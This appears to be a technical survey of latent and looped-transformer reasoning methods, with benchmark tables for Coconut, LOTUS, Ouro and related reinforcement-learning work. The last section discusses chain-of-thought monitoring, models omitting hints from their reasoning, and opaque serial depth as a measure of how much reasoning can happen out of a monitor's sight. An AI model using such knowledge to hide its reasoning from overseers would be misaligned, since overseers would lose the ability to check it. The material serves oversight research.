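On the word problems in GSM8K, Coconut's latent thoughts did help, but it scored lower than written reasoning. With GPT-2 it scored 36.6 percent against 42.7, according to figures collected by Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. With the larger Llama model it did even worse, at 33.2 percent against 58.4. The developers of SIM-CoT, a later method, attribute this to the thoughts becoming nearly identical, much as the hidden states did in Huginn's first failed run.

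### The gap grows with model size

Later methods give the thoughts more specific targets, which they take from written chains:

- **CODI** pulls one of the model's hidden states toward the state that a model has after reasoning in writing.
- **SIM-CoT** adds a second model during training, which has to reconstruct each written step from the thought that replaced it.
- **PCCoT** uses a target like CODI's but computes all the thoughts in parallel by Jacobi iteration, the method that Zeng and colleagues used in pretraining.
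- **KaVa** builds on PCCoT and trains the thoughts to match a compressed version of a written chain's key-value cache.

The table shows GSM8K accuracy, in percent, for three base models. The last row is LOTUS, the method that Fan and colleagues propose. The scores come from several papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
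|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | – |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| PCCoT | 49.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| KaVa | – | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

In GPT-2, several latent methods match written reasoning, and PCCoT beats it by 7 points of accuracy. In the largest model, PCCoT trails written reasoning by 17 points and SIM-CoT trails it by 9. Written reasoning raises that model's accuracy by 33 points over answering directly, and SIM-CoT achieves 72 percent of this gain. In GPT-2, SIM-CoT achieves nearly all of the corresponding gain. A method that performs well in a very small model may therefore be much less useful in a larger one.

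Latent-reasoning models also get some of their correct answers without using their latent thoughts. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CODI still solved around 30 percent of GSM8K problems with no latent thoughts. The accuracy of CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average representation of several written tokens, fell to nearly zero without them. Stricter training targets made models rely on their thoughts, but those thoughts then represented fewer alternative solutions.

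### LOTUS: looping over a block of blank positions

Fan and colleagues blame the growing gap on two features of earlier methods. Some produce thoughts one after another, as slowly as writing the same number of tokens, and most give each thought only an indirect target. LOTUS changes both:

1. The model reads the question once and stores its attention keys and values.
2. It adds 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one written step.
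3. All of the model's layers run over the 150 positions together, in six loops. Each loop starts from the same learned vectors plus the previous loop's output.
4. The model writes the answer, using the final hidden states at those positions.

During training, each position also has to predict one token of a written solution through the model's ordinary output step. For a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, the first block has to predict "16-3-4=9" and the second "9\*2=18". The model makes these predictions only in training and never turns the blocks into text when it answers a question.

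Predicting every token separately could produce an incoherent chain. Suppose James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. One solution calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and then 180 × 3 = 540. Another calculates 3 × 3 = 9 and then 9 × 60 = 540. Separate predictions might mix the two into "3 × 60 = 9". The final answer can still be correct, because the model computes all the hidden states together and answers from them. The training objective also penalizes wrong answers, which favors hidden states that are consistent with each other.

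LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written reasoning at all three model sizes, and within 1 point in the largest model when Fan and colleagues added CODI's target. On three other sets of word problems, the largest model averaged 63.9 percent with LOTUS and 62.1 percent with written reasoning, although LOTUS scored a point lower on the hardest set. When the training solutions used full sentences instead of short expressions, the two methods were practically tied on GSM8K, at 68.1 and 68.4 percent.

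Fan and colleagues changed parts of the method to see what mattered. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model for each row of this table.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.0 |
| No targets from written steps | 63.3 |
| CODI's single target instead | 64.4 |
| Targets at every loop instead of only the last | 68.2 |
| 1 position per step | 49.7 |
| 5 positions per step | 67.5 |
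| 2 loops | 14.6 |
| 4 loops | 52.6 |
| 5 loops | 68.1 |

The looped design slightly outscored SIM-CoT even without targets from written steps, so the improvement comes from both the loops and the targets. The number of loops mattered most, but the score of the model trained with only two loops is misleadingly low. It is far below the 38.3 percent of a model trained to answer directly, and the six-loop model scored 40.0 percent when stopped after two loops, so the two-loop training must have gone wrong. Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop didn't help.

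Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS with about as many loops as the problem has written steps, and it may need that many. Six blocks cover 99 percent of the training solutions. For a longer solution, the model writes out the remaining steps. LOTUS fixes the number of blocks, their width and the number of loops in advance, so it cannot yet use more hidden computation on a harder problem.

### A stronger written baseline

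The written reasoning in these comparisons was also weaker than it could have been. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model scores 75.8 percent on GSM8K without further training, when it writes its reasoning in its own words. Fan and colleagues got 71.5 percent after training it on short expressions and 68.4 percent after training it on full sentences. The two groups may have used different prompts, but imitating the training solutions seems to have made the model worse. LOTUS therefore matches a model trained on the same solutions but scores about 6 points below the original model.

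Tire and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the original model unchanged. They train a small additional network of 107 million parameters to read the model's hidden states and produce 16 vectors that replace the first few reasoning steps. The vectors go in after the question, and the model then writes the rest of its reasoning and the answer.

The added network raised accuracy from 75.8 to 79.3 percent and cut the time per problem by 19 percent. Accuracy also rose in the other three models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. However, the added network was trained on word problems and rewarded for correct answers, while the original model was not, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than the hidden computation.

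*INTACT* shortens written reasoning without eliminating it. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) also combines written and latent reasoning. Its method, VITAL, does part of the reasoning in hidden states and may write out only a few tokens of it.

### Compressing a whole chain

LOTUS assigns each hidden block to a particular written step. Other methods compress the whole chain into a small set of vectors and train a model to produce these vectors from the question alone. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, do this with FLaRe, which starts from eight vectors of random noise and refines them together over 20 steps. On arithmetic problems, FLaRe reached 97 percent of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

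A more exact code made the model's answers less accurate. When Ouali and colleagues used 32 vectors instead of eight, the share of chains they could recover word for word rose from 96.8 to 99.4 percent, but the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 47.1 to 25.4 percent. The model has to produce the code without seeing the chain, so a more detailed code gives it more to get right.

Writing out the solution still improved accuracy. The best early version of the model answered 50.7 percent of problems correctly from its hidden thoughts. When a separate decoder turned the same thoughts into written solutions, 61.3 percent of them ended in the right answer.

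*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) combines a compressed chain with loops and tests the result on programming. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, LLoCoT, runs all its layers twice over 64 hidden positions, predicts the compressed chain, and then writes the program. The table shows LLoCoT's average score on four sets of short Python tasks.

| Training | Average score, percent |
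|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 57.3 |
| Programs only | 62.7 |
| Written reasoning, then programs | 63.2 |
| NF-CoT, which produces the hidden thoughts one at a time | 62.0 |
| LLoCoT | 63.6 |

LLoCoT matched written reasoning on these tasks, but written reasoning was only half a point better than training on the programs alone. Because neither adds much, these tasks can't show whether hidden computation replaces written reasoning. The written chains were also short, roughly 80 tokens.

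Adding loops also made little difference. In a simpler version of the model, the average was 62.9 percent with one loop, 63.1 with two, 63.2 with three and 61.7 with eight. Grau García and colleagues got a slightly larger gain by feeding the first loop's prediction of the chain into the second loop.

### Ouro-Thinking: loops and written reasoning together

These methods all add hidden reasoning to a model after ordinary pretraining. Ouro, which loops from the start of pretraining, should be a better test of whether latent computation learned in pretraining can replace chain-of-thought training, but its Thinking versions also reason in writing. They were fine-tuned on 8.3 million examples, including 3.5 million in mathematics and 3.2 million in code, with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. They run four loops for every token they write.

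Zhu and colleagues compared these versions with the Qwen3 models, which also reason in writing. BeyondAIME is a harder set of competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Scores are percentages.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token, counting every loop | 5.6 billion | 10.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
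| AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 32.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 22.0 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 71.6 | 76.4 | 56.4 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 34.0 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA | 45.5 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 59.1 |

Ouro does very well for its size. The smaller version scores about twice as high as Qwen3-1.7B on both AIME contests. This advantage mostly disappears against models that use similar computation per token. The smaller Ouro is roughly level with Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and 9 points behind on GPQA. The larger Ouro is about level with Qwen3-8B on two of the mathematics tests but well behind on both AIME contests and on GPQA.

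The scores are also somewhat noisy. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and the larger Ouro model scored 70.3 percent on the 2024 contest with three loops but 64.7 percent with four.

These results show that loops and written reasoning work together, but not that loops can replace the writing, because every model in the table wrote out its reasoning. A test of replacement would limit how many tokens each model could write and measure whether Ouro lost less accuracy than an ordinary model. If Ouro needed only a quarter as many tokens for the same score, writing fewer tokens would roughly offset the extra computation from its four loops.

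### Learning from the chains they replace

Nearly all the latent methods in these contests learn from written chains, though they use them differently.

| Method | What it takes from a written chain |
|---|---|
| Coconut | The steps that remain after the thoughts |
| CODI | The hidden state after the chain |
| SIM-CoT | The text of each step |
| KaVa | The chain's compressed key-value cache |
| LOTUS | Every token of each step |
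| FLaRe and LLoCoT | A compressed code for the whole chain |
| *INTACT* | The effect of the first steps on the rest of the solution |

Even the version of LOTUS trained without targets for its hidden blocks depended on written reasoning. Fan and colleagues started from a model they had already trained on written chains and removed the written steps in stages, as Coconut does.

The methods can still be useful despite this dependence, because a developer needs the chains only during training and the finished model can then save time on every question. But for hard problems, good chains come mostly from models that have already had chain-of-thought training, so compressing their reasoning cannot replace that training.

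FLaRe depends somewhat less on written reasoning in its second stage of training. The model receives new questions with only the final answers, generates several hidden thoughts for each question, and learns from the thoughts that decode to a correct solution. It still needs the first stage to learn what a thought should look like, and it needs a decoder to turn thoughts into written chains so that they can be checked.

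The clearest exceptions are models that learn hidden computation from general text, such as Huginn and the model by Zeng and colleagues. Ouro also learned this way for most of its pretraining, but its last stage before fine-tuning included worked solutions. None of these models has matched a written-reasoning model on hard mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

### Time, computation and memory

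Latent reasoning mainly saves time. LOTUS spent 133 milliseconds reasoning about a word problem, compared with 339 for reasoning written in short expressions. Including the time to read the question and write the answer, LOTUS was 2.1 times as fast. The version of LOTUS trained on full sentences spent 141 milliseconds reasoning, compared with 964 for reasoning written in full sentences.

LLoCoT began its answer after 0.09 seconds, compared with 3.17 seconds for written reasoning. Total response time fell by a smaller proportion, from 15.2 seconds to 11.5, because most of it went into writing the program.

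Latent reasoning can save time even when it takes more arithmetic than written reasoning. In the same tests, CODI took 88 milliseconds for six thoughts, or about 15 milliseconds per pass. At that speed, the short written chains averaged only about 23 tokens. LOTUS updates 150 positions in each of six loops, or 900 in all, so by this rough estimate its reasoning uses almost 40 times as much computation as those chains. It is still faster because the chip can process 150 positions together in not much more time than it needs for one. LLoCoT used 1.6 times as many operations per response as written reasoning.

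Both groups measured speed with one request at a time. In a service that handles many requests together, the extra operations would add more time and the speedup would probably shrink.

Latent reasoning can also use more memory. LLoCoT's memory use peaked at 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 for written reasoning. LOTUS's 150 hidden positions take up more of the key-value cache than a 23-token written chain.

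The latent methods tested here have replaced only short chains of thought. If 150 positions and six loops could replace a chain of 10,000 tokens, a model would use less than a tenth of the computation and a small fraction of the cache, but a chain that long contains far more than six steps.

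## Can reinforcement learning improve reasoning that has no words?

Some latent methods learn from written chains of thought, but reinforcement learning needs only questions with checkable answers. In principle, it could therefore teach a model hidden reasoning that no one has written down. However, reinforcement learning usually works by trying random alternatives, and hidden reasoning normally contains no randomness.

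### Random tokens and fixed hidden states

Suppose a model solving a word problem writes "add" as its next step 70 percent of the time and "multiply" 30 percent of the time. Over 16 attempts, it will probably write both. If the attempts with "multiply" end in the right answer more often, training raises the probability of "multiply". The update for each token is the attempt's score times the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

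Hidden states have no such probability, because they come from fixed arithmetic and are the same in every attempt. Jung (2026) explains in *Dropout-GRPO* that if Coconut gives its most likely answer after its continuous thoughts, all the attempts earn the same reward, so every score is zero.

The problem is less severe for a looped model that writes text. Each token depends on the loops that produced it, so the gradient from the reward reaches all of them. Training can adjust the loops to make rewarded tokens more likely, but it still cannot compare two lines of hidden reasoning about the same text.

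### Adding randomness to hidden thoughts

Jung varies Coconut's thoughts by switching off a random set of the network's units in each attempt. The same units stay off for the whole series of thoughts and are switched off again when the update is computed. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.3 to 29.0 percent, or about 23 more problems out of 1,319. So the model can learn from such variation, but the gain is small.

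A more common approach is to add Gaussian noise to the hidden states, which gives each one a probability density. Suppose the model computes 1.00 for one number in a hidden state, and noise turns this into 1.08 in a successful attempt and 0.95 in a failed one. Training then raises the value the model computes, toward 1.08 and away from 0.95.

Exploring by adding noise is difficult because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 2,048 numbers moves the state a distance of about 4.5, but typically only 0.1 along any one useful direction. Most of the variation is therefore irrelevant to the answer, whereas sampling words can produce sensible alternatives, such as "add" and "multiply". *Beyond Imitation* (2026) attributes the weak results of noise-based methods partly to this unconfined exploration. It also reports that reinforcement learning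 did not reliably improve SIM-CoT, one of the better methods for learning thoughts from written steps. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes similar instability in a method that adds noise to mixtures of tokens.

Two other approaches give the training more guidance:

- **Learned scores.** *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) trains a value model to estimate from a hidden state whether the answer will be correct. It then trains the main model to produce states with high estimates. The risk is that the model finds states that fool the estimator.
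- **Sampled changes.** *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a small component sample how many changes to make to the hidden state, and the direction and size of each one. The reward for a change is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed cost. This is reinforcement learning on the hidden reasoning itself, with a separate reward for each step.

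### Ouro's failed attempts

Zhu and colleagues twice tried reinforcement learning on Ouro's Thinking versions, but neither attempt significantly improved the model. These versions write out their reasoning, so the randomness that reinforcement learning needs came from the written tokens.

In the first, they wanted to keep the exit gate, but the fast software that generates attempts could not vary the number of loops. They therefore ran all four loops, sampled each token from the last one, and then worked out where the gate would have stopped. The update used the penalties only up to that loop. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 at loop 4 but only 0.10 at loop 2, where the gate would have stopped. The update then trains loop 2 on a token that it would rarely have produced.

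The second attempt avoided this mismatch by using four loops throughout. Training ran normally, but the model did no better than before. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage may have left little room for improvement. The model could still stop early when that helped, even though this training had always used four loops.

Later work supports their explanation. *ScaleRLT* (Lu, Ni and Li, 2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the smaller Ouro before the imitation stage, with four loops for every token. After 100 updates, the model's accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems rose from 34 to 90 percent. Much of that gain came from learning how to present an answer. The model had to finish within 512 tokens and put its answer in a box, and at first only 49 percent of its responses ended within the limit. Zhu and colleagues had measured 79 percent accuracy for the same model when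 they included worked examples in the prompt, so the improvement in reasoning was probably nearer 11 points than 56.

Lu and colleagues also trained a version that predicted most tokens after two loops and every fourth token after four. They computed each update at the depth that had produced the token, and accuracy rose from 23 to 82 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with a varying number of loops, at least when the depth follows a fixed pattern. Using four loops for every token still gave better results in less training time.

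### Rewarding every loop

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, offer a different explanation for Ouro's failure. The usual update depends directly only on the last loop's prediction, and they argue that this gives the earlier loops too little guidance. Ouro can predict a token after any loop, so their method, RLTT, includes all four predictions:

- usual update: score × gradient of log P₄(token)
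- RLTT: score × gradient of Σ wₜ × log Pₜ(token)

Pₜ is the token's probability after loop t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Williams and Tureci use the gate's stopping probabilities as weights. In the earlier gate example, loop 2 would get a weight of 0.40 and loop 4 only 0.16.

RLTT gives the early loops a more direct signal, but it does not identify which loop helped. All four loops receive the same score, even if loop 2 made a mistake that loop 3 corrected. It also trains the early loops on tokens sampled from the last loop, much like Ouro's first attempt.

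Williams and Tureci trained both sizes of Ouro-Thinking on contest mathematics. On four hard mathematics tests, RLTT beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 5.8 points in the smaller model and 10.9 in the larger. The RLTT models also wrote shorter solutions, though the reward depended only on the answer.

In *Beyond the Last Loop*, Zhang (2026) ran the released code on the smaller model with different problems and much longer responses, and got the opposite result. The table gives each study's average accuracy, in percent, on its own five mathematics tests.

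| Training of the smaller Ouro-Thinking | Williams and Tureci, up to 3,072 tokens | Zhang, up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.7 | 62.3 |
| RLTT | 46.0 | 50.2 |
| ELGO, Zhang's method | – | 64.2 |

The token limits may explain much of the disagreement. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 16.7 percent with the short limit and 45.4 percent with the long one. RLTT raised the short-limit score to 26.7 percent but lowered the long-limit score to 32.5 percent. RLTT may therefore teach the model to reach an answer quickly, which helps when the limit is short but hurts when it is long.

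In Zhang's run, the first loop's predictions also became far less varied, with entropy falling from 1.68 to 0.38. Williams and Tureci also saw entropy fall, but interpreted it as growing confidence because their model still benefited from extra attempts. Zhang trained each method only once, for 100 updates, so the result does not show that RLTT always fails with long responses.

Zhang's own method keeps the reward on the last loop and adds a target for each token, calculated by extrapolating the change in probabilities from the first loop to the last. With four loops, the target weights each possible token by P₄^1.5 / √P₁, where P₁ and P₄ are its probabilities after loops 1 and 4, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if only two tokens are possible and the first one's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, its target is 0.67. Zhang computes the target from a copy of the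 model and updates that copy only after the trained model has nearly matched the target.

ELGO scored 1.9 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. But in an earlier study that Zhang cites, using the same extrapolation while answering, without additional training, raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 50.8 to 59.2 percent. Some of ELGO's benefit may therefore come from using the existing loops better.

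### LoopRPT: a reward for each loop on ordinary text

LoopRPT, which Tang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, does not need the model to write a chain of thought. Like Reinforcement Pre-Training, it treats predicting the next token as a small reasoning problem, but the reasoning takes place in the loops. Training works as follows:

1. **Keep a teacher.** The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model, like the baseline in RLP, but it takes in 0.5 percent of the new weights after each update instead of 0.1 percent.
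2. **Choose hard tokens.** The method trains only on the 20 percent of tokens where the teacher is most uncertain.
3. **Set a reference.** The teacher's gate picks a loop to stop at, and its prediction there becomes the standard for that token.
4. **Score every loop.** A loop's reward is the log-probability it gives the correct token, minus the teacher's, minus a charge of 0.02 to 0.03 for each loop beyond the teacher's stopping point. Stopping earlier earns the same amount as a bonus.
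5. **Try different stopping points.** The model runs eight times with random noise in its hidden states. Each run samples a loop to stop at, and training makes the better-scoring stops more likely.
6. **Improve the predictions.** In a run without noise, the model trains on the correct token after every loop, with more weight on loops that score well or where the gate is likely to stop.

Suppose the teacher stops at loop 3 and gives the correct token a probability of 0.30. With a charge of 0.025 per loop, the rewards might be:

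| Loop | Probability of the correct token | Gain over the teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.360 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 0.365 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Loop 4 predicts slightly better than loop 3, but not by enough to cover the extra charge.

The reinforcement learning in step 5 trains the decision of when to stop, which has only four options. Step 6 trains the predictions with ordinary gradients, because the correct token is already known. LoopRPT therefore avoids most of the search through possible hidden states that makes the noise-based methods difficult. Removing the noise left the smaller model's accuracy on hard tokens at 34.8 percent but raised the average number of loops from 3.07 to 3.29. Removing both the weighted training in step 6 and a term that keeps the gate's choices varied cut accuracy to 33.8 percent, slightly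 below the original model's.

Tang and colleagues trained both sizes of Ouro, before the imitation stage, on about 4,200 competition problems with solutions. Accuracies are in percent.

| | 1.4B before | 1.4B after | 2.6B before | 2.6B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens predicted correctly | 33.9 | 34.8 | 34.4 | 37.2 |
| Average loops on those tokens | 3.75 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 2.28 |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 78.2 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
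| GSM8K, answering directly | 29.9 | 43.5 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| BBH, answering directly | 38.5 | 39.3 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The most striking gains are in the GSM8K scores without written reasoning, which rose by 14 and 26 points. Tang and colleagues do not report these scores for a model that continued ordinary training on the same solutions, so part of the gain may come from the extra training in mathematics. Answer format may also affect the scores. The smaller original model scored 72 percent on the full MATH test but only 21 percent on MATH-500, a sample of the same problems, which suggests that the scoring missed many correct answers.

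They also report that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the smaller model's GSM8K score from 78 to 4 percent. They attribute this to rewards that arrive only at the end and cannot guide the individual loops. But Lu and colleagues trained the same model successfully with such rewards. The failed run used a learning rate five times as high as theirs, so its settings seem a more likely cause than the loops.

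### Reinforcement without sampling

*Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining* (Subbaraj, Abbes et al., ICLR 2026) adds a small looped component to a standard language model that refines a hidden state several times for every token. The model learns to predict the next token after each refinement. Training alternates between batches of general text and batches chosen for reasoning. On the reasoning batches, an extra objective maximizes the probability of the correct next token. An optional penalty encourages better predictions after later refinements than after the first.

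This objective needs no random attempts. If a guess earned a reward of 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, the average reward would be p, the probability of the correct token, which the model already computes. Ordinary pretraining maximizes log p. Maximizing p instead puts less weight on hard cases, just as maximizing average reward does on checked problems. Training on p alone would neglect the hardest tokens, but Subbaraj and colleagues combine it with the usual penalty. Their abstract gives no model sizes or scores.

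### A new form of post-training

The main experiments on looped models all started from a finished Ouro.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.4B | Grade-school problems | Final answer |
| Williams and Tureci | 1.4B and 2.6B, Thinking | Contest mathematics | Final answer, applied to every loop |
| Zhang | 1.4B, Thinking | 14,684 mathematics problems | Final answer, plus a target for each token |
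| Tang and colleagues | 1.4B and 2.6B | About 4,200 problems with solutions | Next-token prediction at each loop |

In the first three, the model still wrote out its reasoning, and the reward depended on the conclusion it reached. All three therefore apply chain-of-thought training to a looped model and don't remove the need for such training.

LoopRPT could in principle become part of pretraining, since its rewards can be computed from any text. Tang and colleagues also ran it on 100,000 examples of mathematics, code and science, with similar results. But that is still far less data than Ouro's pretraining used, and the examples also contained worked reasoning. A run took about twice as long as ordinary training on the same text, which would add a lot of time to a whole pretraining run. Even after LoopRPT, the larger Ouro model scored 18 points lower on GSM8K when it answered directly than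 when it wrote out its reasoning.

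## How much reasoning can a model do out of sight?

Training a model's loops can help it solve problems without writing any steps, as Tang and colleagues found with the larger Ouro. Answering directly saves time, but it leaves only the answer for a person to check. Developers who want to oversee such models need to know how long a design lets a model compute between readable words, and how hard a problem a trained model can solve in that interval.

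### Why hard tasks make reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations argue that developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They call this method promising but imperfect, and warn that changes in how developers build models could make it stop working.

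The argument for monitoring a model's chain of thought rests on the fixed depth of an ordinary transformer. If a task needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write some of them down. For example, a coding agent planning a change that takes hundreds of dependent steps to work out would have to write parts of the plan in its chain of thought, where another model can look for anything harmful.

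The model could in principle write these steps in a form that nobody understands. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a reason to expect ordinary language instead. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, so it learns to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning adds an incentive to write whatever leads to correct answers. They think reinforcement learning has so far shaped chains of thought less than pretraining has, but that much more of it could change that.

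A useful chain also has to be complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure legibility (how easily a reader can follow the chain) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). Latent reasoning mainly threatens coverage, because a model can do part of its reasoning in hidden states and still write clearly about the rest.

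The argument barely applies to easy tasks. If a harmful action takes only a few steps to plan, the model doesn't have to write any of them down. For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous abilities models have without a chain of thought.

### How much a monitor learns from the chain

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They come in three kinds:

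- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain that the change affected the model's behavior.
- **Process:** Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model used.
- **Outcome:** The monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

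The monitor is another language model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of these evaluations, scores it by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

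In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more computation helped more when it could read the chain. Most of the reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor overall, but monitors did poorly on a test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

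OpenAI also found that monitorability rose early in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. It separately trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. At equal ability, a small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. Using the small model takes more computation when answering and sometimes lowers accuracy slightly, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model's results were far from the trend.

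This result is a reason for concern about looped models, although OpenAI's model family was not described as looped. Larger models do more computation per token, which gives them more capacity to reason in hidden states. Ouro gains a similar capacity by running its layers four times.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped the monitor. The improvement was larger when the monitor could read the chain of thought the model wrote before replying, and not only the reply. The models often included relevant information in their chains of thought but left it out of their answers.

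Chains of thought can also omit information that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions. Among cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. These results are compatible with the argument about hard tasks, because copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models struggled to hide relevant information from a monitor on tasks they could do well only by writing out their reasoning.

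A chain of thought is better evidence about long reasoning than about short decisions. How much reasoning counts as "long" depends on how much the model can do without writing out steps.

### Measuring the longest hidden computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much reasoning a model can do out of sight by its opaque serial depth. Counting layers gives a rougher answer because designers can divide a network into layers in different ways. They break the computation into a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers and mark the points where people can read what passes through. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids those points. If several circuits compute the same thing, the shallowest one of reasonable size sets the depth. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit they know.

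For example, take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs (2 rounds), apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs (2 rounds) | 3 |
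| Whole network | | 9 |

All four units in a layer work in parallel, so widening the layer adds depth only by making the sums longer. Adding 2,048 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and adding 4,096 takes 12.

Ordinary scaling increases a model's depth more slowly than its parameter count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand an upper bound on depth of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, both at their maximum text lengths. The second model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower still for their size, because developers can add parameters as extra experts in the same layer.

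The design matters far more than the size. Leaving out the slowly growing logarithms, the bounds grow as follows:

| Design | What the hidden depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes its reasoning | Number of layers |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | Number of layers plus number of tokens |
| Continuous thoughts | Number of layers times number of thoughts |
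| Unreadable memory kept between requests | No fixed limit |

An ordinary transformer can write a million tokens without increasing its opaque serial depth, because each token is readable and the count restarts there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want models with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth. Such models can do long computations but have to show intermediate results.

### What counts as readable?

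The measure depends on which points one treats as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave some of that to judgment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter rule. Under the definition by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a written token counts as readable if:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code.
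- It comes from that original vocabulary, and not from an expanded set of outputs such as hidden vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers have not directly trained or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, such as encoded hidden states.

Training also must not backpropagate through the token as if it were a hidden state. Coconut's continuous thoughts don't meet these requirements, and neither do mixtures of several tokens, like those in Soft Thinking, or chains of new symbols that have no meaning in human language.

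Ordinary post-training does not change a model's calculated depth, even if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training, from the model's design and training plan alone. The measure therefore shows whether a model must pass its reasoning through tokens that began as language, but not whether a person will understand those tokens after training.

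### Four loops and a thousand thoughts

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate

opaque serial depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

The d term comes from the long sums in a layer's matrix multiplications. The S term comes from attention, which adds up information from every position in the text. The 17 covers shorter sums and other small operations, assuming typical proportions for the attention heads and feed-forward block.

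Ouro 2.6B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, or 2¹¹. With 32,768 tokens of text, or 2¹⁵, each layer has a depth of 44 + 15 + 17 = 76. One pass through all 48 layers therefore has a depth of 48 × 76 = 3,648, and each further loop adds another 3,648.

| Arrangement | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B, one pass | 3,648 |
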